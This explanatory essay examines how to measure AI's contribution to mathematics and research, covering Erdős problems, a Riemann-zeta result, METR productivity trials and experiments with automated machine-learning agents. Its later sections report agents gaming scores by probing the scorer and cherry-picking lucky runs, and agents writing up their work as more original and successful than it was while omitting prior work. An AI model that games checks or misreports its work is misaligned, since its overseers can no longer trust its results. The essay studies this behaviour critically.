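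The experts supplied none of the arguments, but the run would have been almost useless without their grading. Anyone who trusted all 200 graded candidates would have been wrong about 187 of them (93.5%). The experts had to grade 40 candidates for every solution that seemed new. At the end of 2025, this system could find some proofs without experts but still needed them to decide which ones to believe.

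The count of new solutions fell to five in a revision of 5 February, when the team moved Problem 935 to the rediscoveries, and the team counts only four in its longer paper on Aletheia. Further searches for earlier solutions can lower such a count but are unlikely to raise it.

People were also steadily resolving these problems. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" in the database during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, though some of those solutions were also years old. At that rate of between five and six a month, the run's 13 problems amount to about ten weeks of ordinary progress.

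### Two-thirds of the zeros

The Riemann hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 5/12 of the zeros, or about 41.7%, before Claude raised the proven proportion to two-thirds in August 2026, and to 67.2% with a refinement. Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, state that Claude discovered and wrote the argument. They are listed as the authors because they verified it and take responsibility for it.

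The person who ran the sessions was Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician. He had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes his input as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". In the first session Claude tried about 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, one instance of Claude coordinated about 60 others, called subagents, over 54 hours. The result emerged in four steps:

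1. After almost everything had failed, Sumner asked for more ideas. The coordinator proposed seven, including a way to limit the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative eigenvalues of certain matrices. (A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches space in particular directions, and a negative one also reverses the direction.)
2. The subagent that received this task found no negative eigenvalues at all, so the count was useless. It counted the positive ones instead and concluded that at least half of the zeros are on the line.
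3. The coordinator thought this was probably wrong. It sent the argument to three subagents with instructions to find a mistake, and none of them could see the others' work. They found one real gap, which could be repaired.
4. Sumner wrote "Push it to 2/3", and another subagent found a stronger inequality that reached two-thirds.

The argument for one half is short. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue to the matrix. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair also adds at most one, although it counts as two zeros. The matrix can also be calculated from the prime numbers, which shows that if there are N zeros in the range, the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. A standard inequality then implies that at least N² / (4N/3) = 3N/4 of the eigenvalues are positive.

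Suppose there are N = 1,200 zeros, so that at least 900 eigenvalues are positive. If x zeros are on the line, the others form (1,200 − x)/2 pairs. Then x + (1,200 − x)/2 must be at least 900, so x is at least 600. The later subagent's inequality treats the two kinds of zeros separately and gives a lower bound of (2 − 4/3)N, or 800 zeros on the line.

### Encouragement as a human contribution

Sumner seems to have contributed none of the mathematical ideas in the proof. He suggested three starting points, but all failed. Even the target of two-thirds was predictable, since the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier that he would ask for it. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, calls his part "thin in content and decisive in direction".

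The result might still have depended heavily on his encouragement, even though encouraging Claude required no expertise. Claude opened the second session by telling him that none of its earlier ideas was even a partial proof, and that more confidence would not help. It launched a broad search only after he pressed it, so his encouragement was a form of steering. Anthropic could test how much the encouragement mattered by repeating the campaign with a script that sends "keep going" at fixed intervals. The company says a prompt with similar encouragement also helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

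Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* provides better evidence of autonomy than exists for most famous AI results. It reproduces the messages, notes and proofs that the first successful subagent wrote, along with Sumner's last message before that subagent was launched, which asked for "more ideas and directions". It summarizes the subagent's other actions and does not include the model's private reasoning. The published accounts also report the failures within the campaign, including about 30 unsuccessful subagents, but not how many similar campaigns Anthropic's staff ran on other problems.

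### What the experts added afterwards

Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the argument. One of its subagents was at least 99% confident in the new inequality but gave the whole two-thirds theorem only about a 40% chance of being right. Alpöge and Furman then checked the proof, shortened it and related it to earlier work, and two leading specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, commented on the manuscript. Claude also produced a formal proof in Lean with Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, so confirming the theorem no longer depended on the experts' reading.

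The experts do not seem to have made the theorem stronger. The first draft proved that two-thirds of the zeros are on the line, but only that half are both on the line and simple (not repeated). Other instances of Claude, acting as referees, found that the same inequality also gives two-thirds for simple zeros.

In its literature search, Claude had credited four mathematicians with a step that another mathematician, Aryan, had published first. The paper now credits Aryan with publishing it first, and Anthropic has added Aryan's name to its announcement.

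Experts mostly simplified and explained the proof. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, replaced the matrices with a single inequality and obtained two further results. One is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the critical line, or both. *On the Imaginary Part of ζ'/ζ* (2026) explains which obstacle Claude had overcome. Its author had found around 2017 that an identity used in the proof holds without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, but possible clustering of the zeros had kept mathematicians from using it to prove the two-thirds result.

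*Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026) derives the same bound from two much older papers and asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. Perhaps someone could have, but this derivation was found after the answer was known, as was van den Essen's elementary route to a Jacobian counterexample. The number theorist James Maynard says in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seems to provide one.

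### Ten successes and an unknown number of failures

OpenAI published much less about how it obtained the ten Astra results of August 2026, two of which led to the complaints about credit described earlier. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the company said that the tokens (units of text) needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. It did not say how many problems Astra had failed to solve. Willison pointed out this omission on the day of the announcement, although he took the $2,000 to be the cost per problem. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI as calling the ten "a selection".

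Ten successes could reflect almost any success rate, depending on how many problems were attempted. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI mentioned failed attempts on other problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems. The newsletter guesses that Astra solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. The table shows what different numbers of attempts would imply if every attempt cost $200, the average for the ten successes.

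| Problems attempted | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 | $200 |
| 200 | 5% | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The true costs for the lower two rows are probably higher, because a successful run can stop once it produces a proof, but a failed run continues until someone gives up. None of the figures includes the work of the people who, with the model's help, turned the arguments into papers.

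For some purposes, the number of problems attempted hardly matters. Ten correct proofs show that Astra could solve important open problems, however many others it failed on, and $20,000 for such a result would still be cheap. But predicting whether the model will solve the next problem requires the success rate, which here could be anything from 1% or less to 100%.

### Counting from a fixed list

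One solution is to set the list of problems before counting successes. Understanding AI considered Epoch AI's collection of open problems the clearest denominator then available for a success rate, and AI had solved 3 of the 50. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have proposed.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, so AI developers had no say in which problems were on the list. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

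Mathematicians resolved at most 31 of these problems in the 34 years to 2025, which is fewer than one a year. At that rate they would have resolved about half a problem in six months, so without AI nearly all of the 32 would probably still be open. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI does not seem to be good mainly at finding counterexamples.

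The count measures what mathematics gained from AI, but not what AI can do alone. A problem counts as resolved whether the AI worked autonomously or an expert guided it for weeks, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis. It also counts once whether a company made one attempt or thousands. The 32% is therefore very hard to compare with the 0.7% from the Erdős run. The models improved greatly between the two results, but the 0.7% also comes from a single run by one system, while the 32% reflects everything that companies and mathematicians tried over six months.

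### Rerunning joint results with the AI alone

None of these tests determines whether the human contribution to a particular collaboration was necessary. To find out, someone could give the AI the same problem again without its human partner. The test would be most informative with several starting points. For the inequality about noisy channels that three mathematicians reduced to a simpler one, the AI would first get the original inequality and then, if it failed repeatedly, the simpler one. If it succeeded only with the simpler one, the reduction was probably the human contribution it could not replace.

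Contamination makes this test difficult, because a newer model may have learned the published proof in training and any model with internet access can look it up. The test therefore needs a model trained before the proof was published and run without internet access, but developers don't keep old models available forever.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes a benchmark close to this test, in which AI systems try to rediscover solutions to problems that were open until recently. The problem lists need constant maintenance. One problem was removed because its answer was already in the literature, and four others moved from the open list to the solved list after people or AI systems solved them in 2026.

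Even an old model can get a hint from the prompt, as ChatGPT did with the Gaussian moments conjecture. The person running the test also knows that the problem can be solved, and may let the model work longer than anyone would have before that was known.

A team can avoid most of these problems by running the AI alone before the collaboration begins and keeping the transcripts whether or not it succeeds. This can be inexpensive; in the second round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts cost about $12 per problem.

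## Comparing research with and without AI

Rerunning a problem with the AI alone tests one result at a time. Finding out whether AI makes research faster requires comparing many pieces of work done with and without it.

In a randomised trial, the experimenters collect a set of tasks and randomly decide for each one whether the person doing it may use AI. Nobody does the same task both ways, but the two groups of tasks are alike on average, so the difference in results estimates the AI's average counterfactual contribution, meaning what people would have lost without it. If people decided for themselves, they would use AI on the tasks that suit it best, and the comparison would partly measure differences between the tasks.

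### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

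The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of average times gives 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the team's 19% estimate corrects for this.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip was an important precaution. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because code can be wordier and people can split one task into several.

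The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. But the developers were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI.

Screen recordings showed the developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that there was less for AI to help with, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is a reason to doubt any speed-up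 based only on what people report.

### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

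The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to 2 hours each and doesn't change the other six, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 68. If she leaves the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show that AI has no effect.

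The 2025 trial also had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The trial may therefore have made AI look somewhat worse than it was.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reports an overall speed-up of about 6%, or about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speed-ups.

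METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Under any design, recruiting people to work without AI will become more expensive as AI improves, because they give up more by taking part.

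### Trials on research tasks

METR's trials measured software development, which is a large part of AI research but doesn't include choosing a question or deciding which experiment to run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes trials on AI research tasks with three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI.

A trial with all three groups would supply the values that a finished project can't. Suppose people alone score 50 on average, AI alone scores 40, and people with AI score 80. The AI's counterfactual contribution is 80 − 50 = 30, and its Shapley value is ½ × (80 + 40 − 50) = 35. These would be averages for one set of tasks, and would depend on how skilled the people were and on the rules for working together, such as whether people only review the AI's output or take over parts of the task. Chan and colleagues also expect such a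 trial to be expensive, since the participants have to be experts.

In biology, Anthropic has run trials of how much its models help people and has had experts test the models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the models reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered new. When a model went beyond the literature, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. These findings describe the quality of the help but don't include an estimate of how much it sped up the work.

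### What staff report

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers come from asking them. The table compares several of these estimates with METR's measurements. All the figures are multiples of what people would do without AI, so a task that takes 19% longer with AI gives 1/1.19, or 0.84.

| Source | People | Period | Multiple with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 16 developers | February–June 2025 | 0.84 measured, 1.25 believed |
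| METR's second trial | 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 measured |
| METR's second trial | 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 measured |
| Anthropic survey | 132 engineers and researchers | August 2025 | 1.5 reported |
| Anthropic poll | 130 research staff | March 2026 | About 4 reported |
| METR survey | 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | 1.4–2 in value and 3 in speed, reported |

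Exaggeration can't explain the whole gap between 1.22 and 4, because the Anthropic staff were using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on different work. They were also answering a different question. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the poll asked how much more output people produced than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

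"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes these:

- Losing AI would be as bad for the company as slowing all its staff to a quarter of their speed.
- Losing AI would be as bad as losing three-quarters of the staff.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Slowing everyone down is worse than losing the same proportion of staff, because some work can't be divided among more people. If last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, the gain from AI may still be much less than fourfold, since people without it might have chosen different work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that Anthropic had not published the details of its survey. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that AI was worth about as much to Anthropic as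 having all staff work 1.55 times as fast.

To separate speed from value, METR (2026) asked survey respondents how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, what fraction of that value they could have produced in a month without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The first two answers should match, because someone who would have needed two months would have produced half as much in one. They often did not, which suggests that many people find such questions hard to answer even when they have no reason to exaggerate.

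### Biases in each direction

Several things push the reported figures up. People may misjudge the effect, as the developers in the 2025 trial did. METR recruited partly by email, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded, so the sample may favour people with strong views about AI. Anthropic's staff work for the company that sells the model, so they may overestimate how much it helps.

Seven of METR's respondents gave a multiple of ten or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could see public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They may have been correcting for the mistake that the 2025 trial revealed, but they may also have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well.

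Particular contributions can prove smaller than they first seemed, too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes several early claims by staff that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed these up, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic only followed up positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

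Other biases push the figures down. METR's second trial probably missed the most enthusiastic AI users and the tasks AI helps with most. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI may expect more before they report a meaningful gain. Such people may also forget to count a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. Anthropic's poll left out projects that people took on only because AI was available, some of which may have been valuable.

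### The share of code written by AI

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. By May, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

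The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. If an engineer spends a fifth of her time typing code and AI takes over all the typing, AI's share of the code is 100%. But the other four-fifths of her work remains, so she is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast, and less than that if she has to review what the AI wrote. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adds that the share depends on which code people count, for example whether they include scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

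Counting lines of code can also mislead, because AI often writes more than the task needs. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI produced 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast, even though they were slower. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI can likewise make a paper longer without adding to its argument.

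### From part of the work to the whole

A simple formula shows how a speed-up on part of a job affects the whole. Let f be the fraction of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s the speed-up on that part. A job that used to take one month now takes (1 − f) + f/s months, so the speed-up for the whole job is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, then f = 0.9 and s = 10. The job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 months, and S is about 5.3. If AI makes only half of the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 months, and S is about 1.8.

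As AI gets faster, the work it doesn't speed up soon takes up most of the remaining time. Even if AI did its part instantly, S could not exceed 10 in the first case or 2 in the second. A fourfold speed-up is possible only if AI speeds up work that took more than three-quarters of the original time.

The value of f is easy to get wrong. In the first case, the part that AI speeds up takes 90% of the time without AI but 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, with AI. Someone who watched people working with AI and used 47% for f would calculate a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 5.3.

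The formula also assumes that people do the same tasks to the same standard as before, one after another, and that the rest of the work takes no longer than it did. Checking the AI's output violates the last assumption because it adds work. Running several agents at once means tasks no longer happen in sequence, which can make the true speed-up higher than the formula's estimate.

### New tasks and cheaper exploration

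People rarely keep doing the same mix of tasks once some of them take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. AI then halves the time each change takes, and she uses the time she saves to make four more changes a day.

Her old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 33%, matching the formula for f = 0.5 and s = 2. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 50%. METR shows that the gain in value lies between these two figures if people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. The 2025 trial is a reason to doubt that they know this.

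The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week using AI to make a website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. She might truthfully report being almost four times as fast, though she would never have made the website by hand and it may be worth very little. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such work "Cadillac tasks" and suspect that it is common. Anthropic (2025) found that staff would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Some of this was tidying up or building convenient tools, but some was exploratory research.

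The formula can also underestimate the gain when AI makes exploration faster. Suppose a scientist spends half of each month teaching and the other half testing one idea, and AI makes the testing ten times as fast. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.8 for the whole job. But she doesn't have to teach more, so she can test ten ideas a month instead of one. If each idea has an independent 5% chance of working, her chance of finding at least one that works in a month rises from 5% to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The gain would be smaller if she had already been testing her best ideas first, or if the tests needed computing power she didn't have.

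Computing power seriously limits AI research, because people have to test promising ideas at large scale. For this reason, Anthropic estimated in the Mythos Preview system card that a fourfold gain in staff productivity made overall AI progress less than twice as fast. Redwood Research reached a similar estimate of about 1.75 times as fast. It assumed that research speeds up by the productivity gain to the power of 0.55, so a fourfold gain makes research about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood applied this speedup only to the two-thirds of progress it attributes to research, with the rest coming from larger training runs.

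Anthropic and Redwood disagree much more about how large a productivity gain would double the pace of progress. Anthropic thought staff would need a gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed, while Redwood thought a gain of about 5.3 would be enough. Neither figure comes from a trial. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It had seen early signs of possible acceleration, however, and warned that its indicators lag behind events.

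### Metrics for the automation of AI research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that AI companies and outside organisations could track. Four mainly concern oversight: tests of whether a company would catch an AI sabotaging its research, tests for misaligned behaviour, records of defects in AI-generated work, and records of actual sabotage attempts. The other ten relate more directly to how much research AI is doing or how fast it advances.

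| Metric | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Which parts of research AI could do | Tests leave out long projects with unclear goals |
| Trials with people, AI and both | Whether people still improve the result | Expensive, and sensitive to who takes part |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How quickly AI methods are improving | Doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement |
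| Staff surveys | Where people find AI useful, and whether safety teams gain as much as others | Subjective |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences choices such as which model to train | Doesn't show whether the decisions were good |
| Researchers' time allocation | Whether people are moving from doing research to directing and checking AI | Hours don't measure output or mental effort |
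| Headcount and spread of performance | Whether fewer people can do the work, and whether skilled AI users are pulling ahead | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Use of computing power | Whether more of it goes to AI agents working inside the company | Companies may classify uses differently |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from staff to computers | Larger training runs have the same effect |
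| List of AI permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Actual practice may differ from the rules |

Time allocation is the most useful of these for the speed-up formula, because a record of how people spent their time before they had AI would supply f. A company that starts keeping records now can only observe how people spend their time with AI. Headcount is harder to interpret. AI can make each researcher more valuable until it can replace them, so a company might hire more people while automating much of their work.

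The capital share is the share of research spending that goes to computing. A company that spends $600 million on computing for research, $300 million on research staff and $100 million on other research costs has a capital share of 60%. If it doubles its spending on computing to train a larger model, the share rises to 75%, even if AI does no more of the research. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining this metric with a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power.

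Even good metrics could miss a sudden change. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 10%, setting the direction of research, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of ten. Automating that last 10% would remove the limit, though it might look like a small change in the metrics.

Outsiders would also find most of these figures hard to check, because companies would collect them internally and might want to understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could run the surveys or verify the results. Anthropic already tracks several measures of its own acceleration, but it has removed many of them from its public risk report because it considers them sensitive.

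## Experiments with AI agents doing machine-learning and alignment research

Surveys and trials measure how much AI helps people who are still doing the research. In four experiments from 2026, AI agents instead took on whole machine-learning projects and worked for days with little human help. In two of them, both connected with Anthropic, the agents beat human researchers, but in the other two they fell far short of what people had achieved. The experiments used different models, but people had also chosen different ways beforehand to score the work and different human results to compare it with.

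### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

If AI systems become more capable than their human supervisors, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the human. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

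Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

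Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. The 0.23 therefore fairly measures what a week of tuning achieves, but a human team trying to solve the problem might have done much better.

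The agents came up with most of the specific ideas. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, checks how well each weak label fits the way the strong model already groups similar texts, then trains on the half of the labels that fit best. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien" and report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

However, people had assigned those directions. In the best runs, each agent started with a different, loosely worded line of research. Without these starting directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. More detailed guidance made things worse in earlier trials, where agents had to choose from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance or follow a fixed sequence of steps.

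### Gaming the score

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. They found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model's labels.
- On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked.
- They trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
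- They extracted correct labels from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. They used the chat task for their main result because it was the hardest to game. But picking lucky runs is possible on any task, so the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated.

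A better test is whether the methods work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the mathematics and coding tasks, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both tasks, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly for the larger model, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

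### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made the score harder to game. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and complying with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, the agents worked to improve on three to five sets of test questions, or benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

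fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

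The agents never saw the test questions. A separate copy of Claude read their code and rejected banned shortcuts, such as copying answers from a more capable model. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure completely hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, they also reduced the bad behaviour in audits where another AI model invented new situations to provoke it. This is considerably stronger evidence of transfer than the evidence in the weak-to-strong study.

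However, the methods may have made the models less useful. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, which is hard to attribute to chance, and in five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The study's check for lost abilities flagged none of these drops, but it could only reliably catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor that read the agents' records flagged about 2.4% of the 1,601 methods as involving cheating. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a failure came from a cheating attempt.

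### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and together they supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

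The people had a serious disadvantage because, unlike the agents, they couldn't see how their ideas scored and revise them. The agents' result for each failure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with the best of about four human ideas. Even if every method were equally good and the scores differed only through random noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

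The agents and the researcher cost similar amounts. Running five agents for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model use, not counting the computers that trained the target models. Eight hours of a researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. For that money, the researcher produced about one idea, while the agents produced and tested around 150.

In another comparison, 30 runs started from one of the human ideas and 30 did not. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need a researcher to set their direction. They still depended on researchers' published ideas. Every run began with AI agents compiling a survey of the literature, and the methods followed it closely. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used an approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used one established family of training methods. When Chen and colleagues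 removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the share of possible improvement fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they only tried this once.

Anthropic's production models are harder to improve than small open ones. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent had been optimizing for that audit, so the audit was not an independent test here, although it had been for the small models.

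### Inventing a method that people had already found

Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human invention without having seen it. The agents had to devise a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

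*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced SDPO, the human-invented method used for comparison, in January 2026. In much of reinforcement learning, a model receives only a score for each attempt. The paper points out that many tasks also produce written feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed. SDPO lets the model use this feedback to act as its own teacher, which gives it much more detailed guidance from each attempt.

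Epoch's researchers chose the task and supplied the starting code but did not tell the agents which method to try. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processing unit (GPU) time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. An agent's score was its improvement over the existing technique, as a share of SDPO's improvement over that technique.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

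Both models described their work as more successful and more original than it was. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had started from it. An agent's report is therefore at least as unreliable as a human author's statement for judging what the AI contributed. The difference is that Epoch could check the agents' reports against their reasoning.

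Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch gave it the paper. So the agents had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work.

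SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded. Many human teams also spend 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a better technique and find nothing, and they rarely publish the result. A fairer human baseline would be several teams given the same starting code and budget.

### Two questions without a numerical score

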